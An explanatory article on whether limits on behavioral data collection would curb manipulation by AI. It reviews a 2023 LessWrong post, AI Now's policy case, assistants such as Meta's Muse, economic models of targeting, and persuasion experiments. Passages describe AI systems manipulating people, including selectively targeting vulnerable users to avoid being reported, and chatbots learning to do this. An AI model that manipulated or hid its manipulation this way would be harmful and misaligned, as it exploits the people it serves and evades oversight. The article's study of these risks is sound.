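# Limits on behavioral data collection as a safeguard against manipulation by AI

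## The proposal and where it came from

Many countries have laws that limit what companies may record about people online and what they may do with the records. The best known are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Digital Services Act (DSA). Lawmakers wrote these limits mainly to protect privacy, but some writers on artificial intelligence think they could also help protect people from manipulation by AI systems. The more an AI system knows about people, the better it should be at manipulating them, whether it does so because its owner wants it to or because its training went wrong. If companies recorded less, or could not feed the records to their AI systems, those systems would have less information to use in manipulating people.

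Limiting behavioral data collection sounds like a plausible safeguard against manipulation by AI. Whether it would work depends on how an AI could use records about people to influence them, and on whether it could gain the same influence in other ways.

### Terms

Behavioral data are records of what a person does, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases, location and bodily signals. Interaction data are the behavioral data that come from using an AI system, such as chat logs, ratings of answers and stored memories. The distinction matters because people who ask a chatbot for advice often state their fears or plans outright, whereas someone would have to infer these from clicks.

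Besides looking things up in records, companies can use them for profiling, inference and tailoring. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits, interests or behavior. Inference means working out facts that the person never stated and nobody recorded, as when an AI guesses a user's age from their spelling. Tailoring, also called personalization, means fitting a message or an AI's behavior to the information held about one person.

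Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of his lungs is persuading him without manipulating him, but a gambling app that sends its offers at the hour when a user is loneliest is manipulating her. Both tailor the message, which is a problem for the proposal because a limit on data would hinder the doctor as well as the app. Value learning, in which an AI learns what people want or care about from their behavior, choices or statements, uses the same data.

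People can want to limit data collection for two reasons. One is privacy, meaning that information about a person should go where that person wants it to go. The other is safety, meaning that no person or machine should have too much power to steer people. A rule can serve one aim without serving the other. For example, a rule might let a company reuse what it learns from its users as long as it removes their names. Meta's personal assistant Muse follows instructions of roughly this kind, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), an analysis of the assistant's internal files. Each user's Muse sends lessons back to Meta to improve the product, but must first remove names and other identifying details. The lessons can include when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. The rule protects privacy because nobody at Meta needs to find out that a particular user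 gives way late at night, but Meta can still learn when users in general are easiest to persuade.

### The 2023 post

*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Its author asked why people who worry about AI catastrophe left privacy to others. The post focused on large stores of data that a company, or later an AI, can tie to one identifiable person, and set aside government surveillance, hackers and strangers who look people up online.

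The author argued that a manipulator needs a model that predicts how the target will react to different approaches. Humans have talked one another into killing with only crude models of each other, and "More data about you = a better simulation of you." A name, phone number, email address or browser fingerprint can link one company's database to another's, and a sufficiently capable AI could assemble the combined database itself by buying data through shell companies or breaking into their systems. Records that do no harm today could therefore be used by any system that obtains them later. For this reason, the author worried more about the existence of a central database than about hacking or companies selling data.

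The author mostly feared a slow change in which people would rely on AI for their picture of the world, AI systems would shift what people want, and human reasoning would eventually stop steering society. The author acknowledged that privacy helps only where the AI works by deceiving people or changing their preferences, and that it does very little against an AI that simply sets out to kill everyone.

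The post suggested end-to-end encryption with keys that only users hold, storage spread over many machines, and AI models that run on a person's own computer. A footnote expressed doubt that two popular privacy techniques would help. Differential privacy adds calculated noise to results so that no single person's record makes a noticeable difference to them, and federated learning trains a model across people's own devices so that the raw records stay on those devices. The footnote gave no reason, but a likely one is that both techniques are designed to let a company learn general patterns without seeing individuals, and a manipulator can use those patterns too.

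The first version of *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* also cited Cambridge Analytica as proof that microtargeting, meaning messages aimed at narrow groups, had already shifted people's preferences with large consequences. The political consulting firm had obtained data on millions of Facebook users and boasted that it could target voters by personality; the scandal broke in 2018. In the comments, a reader (Gwern, according to a later commenter) replied that the firm had not shifted preferences, and that experiments with political advertising had shown its data to be far too crude to make any impact. The author accepted the correction and cut the line. Another commenter asked why the false story had been so easy to believe, and answered that the firm won clients by overstating its effect and that the story suited some people's politics. The commenter added that nobody had needed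 an accurate model of the author to plant the belief.

A forum exchange does not settle what Cambridge Analytica achieved, and one participant insisted that microtargeting can work very well regardless of what the firm did. But after the correction, the post's only remaining evidence was an experiment that Facebook had published, whose effect size a commenter called relatively low, and some anecdotes about people falling for chatbots.

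Other comments challenged the proposal's logic. One reader distinguished an AI that models a particular person from an AI that models people in general, using data from the millions who never bothered about privacy. Careful people can limit what an AI learns about them individually, but they can't stop it from learning about people in general. The author agreed, saw no realistic way to stop general models from improving, and fell back on protecting a few people whose judgment matters most, including AI safety researchers. A reader who had worked in ad targeting made a related objection, that most people fall into predictable groups anyway. Another pointed out that the more data an AI already has about someone, the less it learns from additional data. A thirty-year-old who has always used unencrypted messaging may already have given away more than 90 percent of what there is to learn. That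 figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, a limit that starts today and leaves the old records in place protects people much less than the amount of data it blocks would suggest.

### AI Now and the power of companies

People with quite different worries were arriving at similar rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social and economic effects of AI, made its case soon after California's rules on the subject took effect in January 2023. Its argument built on data minimization, the legal principle that a company may process only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. AI Now uses the term for limits on what data a company collects, what it later does with the data, and how long it keeps them. Under the limit on later use, called purpose limitation, a company may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one.

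AI Now argued that these principles are too vague to be effective. Regulators had not resolved whether almost limitless collection counts as "necessary" for a company whose declared purpose is to earn as much as possible from advertising, and overstretched agencies lacked the capacity to pursue the question. AI Now therefore preferred bright-line rules that ban particular kinds of data collection or particular uses outright, such as using personal data for targeted advertising or collecting biometric data at work. It wrote that such rules could be "a powerful lever" on some of the most worrying AI systems and on the business model that funds them.

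Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, made the economic argument more fully in *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, her July 2024 testimony to a US Senate committee. She argued that large AI systems are extremely expensive, that pressure to recover the cost tends to push firms into predatory business models, and that the biggest technology companies already control an enormous share of the data. Minimization rules, she said, would stop these companies from endlessly combining data gathered for separate purposes, and would apply regardless of what users had clicked "agree" to. As a precedent, Kak could point to a penalty the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had imposed on Amazon for storing children's voiceprints. The commission rejected Amazon's defense that it would use the voiceprints to improve its Alexa assistant.

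AI Now and the LessWrong author would support many of the same rules, but their arguments rest on different assumptions. The LessWrong argument fails if behavioral records do not make an AI much better at manipulating people. AI Now's argument can still hold in that case. For instance, Kak wants restrictions on systems that claim to read people's emotions, partly because the science behind them is faulty. That is a good reason to keep such a system away from job applicants, but it also suggests that the system would be of little help to a manipulator. So evidence that data limits would curb corporate power, or get bad products off the market, is not evidence that they would reduce manipulation.

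### What companies collect in late 2026

When both arguments first appeared, the typical record was still a click or a like. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, published in November 2024, warned that chat logs would be used next for targeted advertising, because people tell chatbots things that advertisers would pay to know, such as details about their health. Collection has since expanded well beyond chat logs.

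OpenAI uses people's conversations with ChatGPT to train it further unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. ChatGPT also builds memories of its users. Early versions mostly saved what users told them to save, but OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that goes through many past chats and writes up what it finds about the user, including things mentioned only in passing. In the company's demonstration, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the answer already takes into account the user's love of wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and dislike of crowded places. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI concedes that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile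 of you on its own*.

Companies sometimes make fine distinctions about how they use this material. OpenAI does not use health records synced from another service for ad targeting or for training its foundation models (the large general models under its products). But its *Health privacy policy* allows it to improve its models with conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings.

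Personal agents, AI assistants that act on a user's behalf, get much wider access. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Each has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel and budgeting among their tasks. In December, OpenAI opened them to a cheaper subscription tier, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta also launched an agent, Muse, in September. It can reach email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps if the user allows it, Fox Business reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*.

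Muse uses this access to do the closest thing yet to the simulation imagined in the 2023 post. TIME found that every hour it updates a file on the user and on the people the user mentions, including people who have never used Muse. It tries to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud". It also records which approaches work; an example in its instructions reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta did not dispute the findings, and said that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can be helpful. That may well be true, but the same note about late-night nudges that helps a good assistant get somebody to book a dental appointment would also help a bad one sell them something.

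Companies' interests conflict with their users' most obviously in advertising. Meta's privacy policy lets it use any data people share with it to target ads and train AI, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), although the Meta AI app has an incognito mode whose chats the company cannot access. Meta set stricter terms for Muse, promising in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that conversations with it do not go to the company's ad systems and that users can opt out of AI training. But Meta acknowledged in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads a person sees.

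### Four routes and one test

Data about people could feed manipulation by four routes, and a given limit may block one and leave the others open.

The LessWrong author had in mind tailoring to one person, in which the AI uses a stored profile to choose the message, tone or time of day that suits the target. Limits on collection and storage directly restrict this. In live sensing, the AI instead reads the person's reactions during the conversation, from wording, hesitation, tone of voice or facial expression, and adjusts as it goes. It need not keep any data afterwards, so a rule about stored records may not apply to it.

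Feedback training adjusts a model to produce more of what users rated well or stayed for. If flattery or guilt keeps people talking, this training can teach a model to flatter or induce guilt, even if nobody intended it and the ratings are anonymous. The remaining route to manipulation is through general models of human behavior, which an AI builds from text and records about people at large, so one person's caution about sharing data has no effect on it.

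For each route, the test is how much manipulation a limit would prevent. This is a stricter test than whether manipulators use data, or whether data help them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can talk 10 people in 100 into a bad purchase by giving everyone the same pitch, and 13 in 100 when it has each person's records. A perfect ban on the records would then protect 3 people in 100, and 10 would still make the purchase. If the AI can infer some of the same information from a few minutes of conversation, the ban would protect fewer than 3.

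## Why data about a person could help a manipulator

Data about a person help a manipulator only if they change what the manipulator does. If an AI would make the same pitch to a woman whether or not it had seen her records, the records do not help it, however intimate they are.

### Tailoring the message

To find out what data are worth for tailoring, compare two success rates. One is the rate an AI gets by choosing the best message for each type of person. The other is the rate it gets by sending everyone the single message that works best overall. The difference is the value V of knowing a person's type:

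V = Σₜ p(t) · maxₘ s(m, t) − maxₘ Σₜ p(t) · s(m, t)

Here t is a type of person, p(t) is the share of the population that belongs to that type, m is a message, and s(m, t) is the fraction of people of type t whom message m persuades. Σₜ means adding up over all types, and maxₘ means taking the highest result any message achieves. The term before the minus sign is the share of the population persuaded when the manipulator picks the best message for each type, and the term after it is the share persuaded when the manipulator has to pick one message for everybody. V is never negative, because a manipulator can ignore data that doesn't help. Decision theorists call V the expected value of perfect information.

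Suppose an AI is selling a worthless investment. Half of its targets are anxious and half are vain, and it has a frightening pitch and a flattering one. A pitch that matches the target's type persuades 12% of people, and a mismatched pitch persuades 8%. Without data, the AI has to send everyone the same pitch, which persuades 10% on average. With perfect data it persuades 12%, so V, the gain from the data, is 2 percentage points. If the data are right three times in four, it persuades 11%, and if they are right only half the time, it persuades 10%. A ban on the data would remove only the gain from the data, so the AI would still persuade 10%.

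The gain disappears if one message works best on both types. Suppose the flattering pitch persuades 12% of the vain and 9% of the anxious, while the frightening pitch persuades 5% of the vain and 8% of the anxious. A researcher would find a clear link between personality and response. But the flattering pitch works better on both types, so an AI would send it to everyone whether or not it had their records.

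Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, make the same point with two imaginary experiments on shop messages. In one, the better message brings in an average of 26.5 per customer, and matching messages to customers' incomes raises this to 26.9. In the other, the better message brings in 31.5 and matching adds nothing, because that message works best at every income. They then reanalyzed two large field experiments in which researchers had tried about 20 nudges to get people vaccinated against flu. Choosing a nudge for each person beat the best single nudge by 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other, in relative terms, largely because the researchers had more relevant information about the people in the second experiment.

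*Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning* (2023) derives a general upper bound on the gain from targeting, based on how much of the variation in people's responses the available data explain. If the data explain none of it, the gain is zero. A limit on data works by lowering this bound, but it may have to remove a great deal of data first, because a few facts can account for most of what the data explain. In an experiment with political ads, according to MIT News' *Study*, using one fact about each viewer gave the whole advantage, and further facts added nothing.

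It's hard to say whether more capable AI will make V larger or smaller. An AI that finds one pitch that works best on almost everyone has little use for records. But human advertisers have the resources to write only a few messages, while an AI can write a new one for each person. Shchetkina and Berman found that, in both flu experiments, the most promising way to increase the gain was to use messages that people responded to less uniformly, so that someone unmoved by one message might still respond to another. An AI that writes for one reader at a time may be well placed to produce such messages.

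### Finding the vulnerable

The formula assumes that the AI will approach everybody. Data can also help it choose whom to approach, even if it uses the same message for everyone. Suppose one script works on the 1% of people who are in the early stages of dementia and fails with everyone else. A swindler with time for fifty phone calls would pay a lot for a list of those people.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) worked out when a scammer needs to select targets. If a success brings a net gain G and a failure costs C, trying everyone is profitable if the share of susceptible people exceeds C/(G + C). When 1% of people are susceptible, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure for trying everyone to be profitable.

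If a success in a scam brings in nine times the cost of a failure, and one person in ten is susceptible, trying everyone exactly breaks even. Suppose the scammer uses data to give each person a score, and the scores rank a susceptible person above an unsusceptible one 90% of the time. By Herley's calculation, the most profitable plan is then to approach about 25% of people, which reaches about 82% of the susceptible. For every 100 people in the population, the scammer makes about 57 times the cost of a failure. In this case the data make the scam worth running, and taking them away might stop it.

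An AI's attempts may cost almost nothing, though. If failed attempts cost nothing, as is nearly true of spam, a scammer has no reason to leave anyone out. An AI that can talk to millions of people at little cost would reach the vulnerable without a list of who they are. Even scammers with limited time can sometimes do without such a list. Herley argues that scammers send far-fetched emails about West African riches because these put off everyone except the most gullible, so the victims select themselves.

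Such an AI would still have a reason to choose its targets if it wanted to avoid detection. Imagine that it approaches a million people, of whom 10,000 are vulnerable, and that each of the others has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. It can expect about 99 reports. If records let it narrow the million down to 20,000 people, including 8,000 of the vulnerable, it can expect about one report. These numbers are invented, but they show how data could greatly help an AI hide its manipulation even if it did little to increase the number of victims. Chatbots trained with simulated users have learned to target the vulnerable ones selectively, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable.

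The other reason is that effort is limited. Herley notes that thieves can steal passwords by the million but have to recruit and manage people to move the money out of the accounts. An AI that needed human helpers, or had to spend weeks winning each victim's trust with limited computing power, would also benefit from knowing which people it was most likely to succeed with.

Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, model a seller who can pay for advertising that makes people want a product more, where a larger effect costs more. In their example, the most that people would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller charges 0.50 without advertising. If advertising has to affect everyone equally, the price rises to about 0.57. If the seller can choose how much to influence each person, it charges about 0.82 and advertises only to people who would otherwise pay somewhat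 less than that, raising what each will pay to exactly that price. A ban on targeting would prevent more than three-quarters of the price rise in this example. Over a wider range of cases, targeting roughly doubled the extra profit from advertising.

Dai and Koh also found that the relative effect of targeting on prices grows without limit as persuasion gets more expensive. This suggests that targeting would matter less to an AI that persuades cheaply. A ban would also have a drawback, because somebody choosing the ads on consumers' behalf could use targeting to get the seller to lower its price to about 0.27. It's not obvious who would do this, since a seller has no reason to.

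Data that helps sellers target people with weak self-control can also help everyone else find what they want. Liu, Sockin and Xiong (2023), in *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality*, model a platform with ordinary products, which people are glad to have bought, and temptation products, which only people with weak self-control buy. Without data, sellers of both have to advertise at random, which shields the weak-willed but makes it harder for anyone to find ordinary products they like. Letting people opt out protects the weak-willed only partly, because firms can infer things about them from the data that others share. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to figures from online commerce, it had several possible outcomes. Total welfare was 16.6% higher in the outcome with the most sharing than in the one with the least, but the gap between strong-willed and weak-willed people was 11.3%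 wider. In the model, no sharing is best if self-control problems are severe enough.

### The glossiness model

The same data can help or harm the same person. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models when a platform with better data helps its users and when it manipulates them. The model has one platform, such as an online shop or an app store, and one user.

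The platform offers the user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to her, or bad, and worth 0. At first she has only a rough estimate of the chance that it's good, say 50%, and she learns more by using it. Only a bad product can disappoint her. It eventually will, and from then on she will pay nothing for it. The longer she uses a product without being disappointed, the more confident she becomes that it's good. The platform charges the most she is willing to pay, which in the model equals her current estimate of that chance.

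Some bad products are also what Acemoglu and colleagues call glossy, meaning they have features that hide their faults for a time. During that time, a bad product doesn't disappoint the user. One of their examples is mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and early success, then make money from in-game purchases. The user knows that some products are glossy and allows for it, but she can't tell which ones.

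Before the platform has big data, it can't tell which products are glossy either. It offers the product that the user thinks is most likely to be good, and if that one disappoints her, it moves on to the next. With big data, the platform can use the behavior of similar users to work out which products start out glossy. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform now knows that these are bad. The user doesn't realize this, so she infers nothing about a product's quality from the platform's choice to show it to her.

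How the platform uses this knowledge depends on how fast the gloss fades. Suppose it has one glossy product and one without gloss, the user gives each a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. The platform knows that the second product has no gloss, so it can put that product's chance of being good at two in three. If gloss fades almost at once, the glossy product will soon disappoint her and stop earning money, while the other may well sell forever. The platform therefore makes more by steering her to the product without gloss, which is also better for her. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.

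If the gloss never fades, the glossy product is the safe choice for the platform, because the user's confidence in it climbs from 50% toward 67% and she pays a rising price for something worthless. The product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, in which case she will find out and stop paying. So the platform offers her the glossy one, and would even if she thought it slightly less promising than the other. This is the manipulation effect. The platform has the same data and the same profit motive in both cases.

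More products make this worse when gloss lasts. With the numbers above, each product has a one in four chance of being both bad and glossy. A platform with two products has a 44% chance of having at least one such product to push, and one with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the result for cases where the platform already has enough products and the user has no strong favorites among them. Makhdoumi explained in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that when a customer sees through one product, the platform can switch to another.

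### What the model implies for limits on data

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest data minimization as one of three remedies, along with telling users how companies use their data and helping rival platforms enter the market. In their model, a limit that kept the platform from learning which products are glossy would put the user back where she was before big data. She would be better off if gloss lasts, although she would still buy a glossy product whenever it looked the most promising. She would be worse off if gloss fades quickly, because the platform could no longer steer her away from bad products. The limit would have to cover other users too, since the platform learns from people like her which products are glossy.

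The same limit could therefore help people in one market and hurt them in another. People notice a poor phone battery within a week, but they can take a useless food supplement for years, or pay into a bad pension plan for decades, without finding out. They may also take a long time to discover that an AI gave them bad advice about politics or relationships. If the model is right, limits on data are most useful where people take longest to discover a mistake. Helping people discover mistakes sooner, for instance through independent product tests, should also make manipulation less profitable, without limiting data collection.

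Manipulation in the model depends on the user not understanding what the platform knows. If she understood, she could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform's extra knowledge would be useless. In a longer version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether users will eventually adapt in this way, and were unsure whether warning them would change their behavior much.

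Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results hold even if the platform makes some errors in identifying glossy products. A partial limit on data collection might therefore not prevent manipulation, since it might only make the platform's estimates a little worse. A more serious simplification is that the model has only one platform. Makhdoumi told Fuqua School of Business that competition might make matters worse, since someone who joins several platforms gives each of them the chance to exploit the same data. The model shows that manipulation would be profitable under certain conditions, but it contains no measurements, and in the 2023 version Acemoglu and colleagues called for research on how common manipulation is.

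Makhdoumi is wary of broad limits on collection, which he said are not easy and "may not always be desirable". He suggested limiting how far platforms can personalize their recommendations. A platform could still learn which products are bad, but it would be less able to push them on the people most likely to fall for them. It would also be less able to match people with products that suit them.

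## Experiments that give an AI data about the person it is persuading

To measure how much an AI gains from having data about the people it is persuading, an experimenter can have it try to persuade two similar groups and give it data about only one. The difference in its success between the groups is what a ban on those data would have prevented. Few experiments make exactly this comparison. Some compare an AI that has data with a human who has none, and others give the AI data about every participant.

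### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the comparison in a series of experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant chatted with one of 19 AI models, and in most cases the model tried to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

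The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the model's replies to each participant. The simplest was to add the participant's starting opinion and their stated reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models further on earlier conversations that came with the same information and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate scoring model used all of this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

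Taken together, the three methods added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. For comparison, models told only to be as persuasive as possible changed opinions by 8.34 points. A perfect ban on the data would therefore have prevented roughly a twentieth of the persuasion.

Other changes made much more difference than tailoring. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training (the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text) were 3.5 points apart. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the gain from tailoring was about as large as the gain from one or two extra claims. The changes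 that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This weakens the case for limiting data, because an AI can mislead people with false evidence without knowing anything about them.

Data about other people were more useful than data about the person being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds, without giving it a profile of the person. Using it to choose replies added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, but much less to that of the leading commercial ones. A limit that covered only records about the person in the conversation would not restrict this method.

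The AI without data could still learn what participants thought and why over about seven turns, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation. A profile might add more in an advertisement or an email, where the target can't answer.

### What the 81 percent figure compares

People who think that personal data make AI far more persuasive often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested an older OpenAI model. In the experiment, 900 people in the US debated either another participant or GPT-4 on topics ranging from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. In half of the conditions, one side received its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent would agree with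 it more after the debate were 81.2% higher.

The baseline for the 81.2% figure is a debate between two humans, neither of whom had any data. The figure therefore reflects both replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. A ban on data would undo only the second change.

GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent were 48.7% higher with personal data about the opponent than without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all, and an experiment with about 150 debates per condition is too small to tell. The original paper called the difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026, in *Author Correction*, after finding a calculation error. Their 2024 working paper on an earlier stage of the experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness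 of Large Language Models*, reported no sign that human debaters became more persuasive when they received the same data.

Odds are also easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30 people in 100 move toward their opponent in a debate between humans, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives about 0.78, so about 44 people in 100 would move. If the probability itself rose by 81.2%, about 54 in 100 would move.

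Salvi and colleagues also reported that, among pairs of debates in which one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with data beat a human without data 64.4% of the time. This is the odds of 1.812 converted to a probability (1.812 divided by 2.812), and 50% would mean the two were equally persuasive. The same conversion gives about 60% for GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without it, again with a wide margin of error.

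Later papers have blurred these distinctions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) says that GPT-4 with data beat humans in about two-thirds of trials, but that figure excludes ties.

The two experiments' results are compatible, because the margin of error in Salvi and colleagues' comparison includes a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found with about 85 times as many people. The data may also have helped more in the debates, because the fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion gave GPT-4 little chance to learn about its opponent in other ways.

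### Profiles that help and profiles that backfire

Some of the best evidence for tailoring comes from studies of single messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies with 1,788 people that messages written by ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. A personality profile may be more useful for persuasion than age or education. But people who only read a message reveal nothing about themselves, so the AI in these studies could not make up for a missing profile.

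Experiments of this kind need to compare a tailored message with a good generic one. Comparing it with a message meant for someone else can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because a badly matched message may do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested generic, tailored and falsely tailored messages. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people in the US, participants read six appeals from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. The tailored appeals suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the falsely tailored ones suited a very different reader.

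In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, the average tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus, the average generic one 11.1% and the average falsely tailored one 11.0%. The relative gain is fairly large, although ten cents is a small sum to give away. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments. The second differed in its participants and its human appeals, which ordinary people now wrote, addressing the tailored ones to people like themselves.

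Participants also rated how persuasive each appeal was on a scale of 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored appeals scored about the same as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94), but its falsely tailored appeals, which used wrong profiles, scored only 4.55. By this measure, filling databases with false information might protect people better than deleting their records, because an AI without a profile can use the generic message. However, an AI with evidence that its profiles were unreliable could also use the generic message.

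Even correct tailoring can backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that they were exaggerating. For some participants, the assistant explained its arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was also warm, using greetings, praise and emojis.

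The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts, on a scale of 0 to 100, and warmth alone had a similar effect. An assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the plain one. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, whichever assistant they got.

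A manipulator would probably use data more cleverly than this. The assistant announced that it would base its explanation on the participant's background, which may have made people suspicious. The arguments were also identical in every condition, so the data could affect only their presentation. An AI that knew someone was worried about money could have chosen a different argument. Still, Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that simply mentioning a person's interests does not make an argument more convincing, and they show how much influence an AI can have without tailoring.

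Tailoring may work better in combination with other methods. In *Tailored Truths*, a 2025 study of debates between people and AI, an AI that only tailored its arguments was less persuasive than one that debated normally, and an AI that only used statistics, which could be made up, was about as persuasive as the normal one. An AI that combined tailoring with statistics was more persuasive than all three. If tailoring does work better in combination, experiments that test it alone could underestimate what a ban on data collection would achieve.

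On the other hand, an AI may need other skills before a profile helps it persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people in the US read texts on ten divisive political issues. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A much smaller model changed opinions more after training on persuasive arguments than before. All the models received profiles, so the experiment can't show how much the profiles contributed.

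Meguellati and colleagues found something similar in advertising. When 400 people compared ads tailored to a personality trait, either openness or neuroticism, they chose the AI's ads about as often as those of human experts, 51.1% to 48.9%. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the ads used general techniques that didn't depend on the reader's personality, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do. Participants preferred the AI's ads by 59.1% to 40.9%.

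### Five days of personal advice

A person might notice and resist a tailored argument in a single chat but gradually come to trust an assistant that remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for such effects by having 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the AI kept summaries of earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, hobbies and psychological traits. For a third, it remembered nothing.

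People in all three groups felt closer to the AI as the days went by, and found it more competent and more useful. The groups with tailoring felt no closer to it than the group without, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it in a test of over-reliance. At the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Since talking to the AI every day had these effects without any contribution from the data, a company could apparently create much of people's dependence on its assistant without keeping any records.

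Tailoring did have some effects, though not all in the expected direction. After the first conversation, people in both tailored groups were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than people in the untailored group. The data can't fully explain this, because the AI with a memory had nothing stored yet. It already had instructions for tailoring its answers, however, and these may have put people off. The group with the survey profiles caught up over the following days.

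The rate of personal disclosures, counted from participants' messages, also grew faster in the memory group than in the untailored group, although the memory group did not report more intimate conversations. If this holds up, remembering what people say could help an AI collect more data about them without their noticing. But the result was exploratory, and the overall difference in disclosures between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

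The AI in this trial was trying to give good advice, so the results don't show what a manipulative AI could have done with the same five days and the same data. That would be hard to test ethically.

### Measuring manipulation as well as persuasion

Most persuasion experiments record whether people changed their minds but not how the AI persuaded them, so an AI that wins someone over with good evidence gets the same score as one that does it by frightening them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, another Google DeepMind team, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, and separately measured what participants believed and did afterwards.

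The experiments covered public policy, investment and health. One group of participants read cards with one-sided information. A second group talked to a Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as steering them toward a risky fund, but was told not to deceive them. A third group talked to a Gemini that also had a hidden goal and was told to use the manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, invest it, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The organizations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed real money was at stake.

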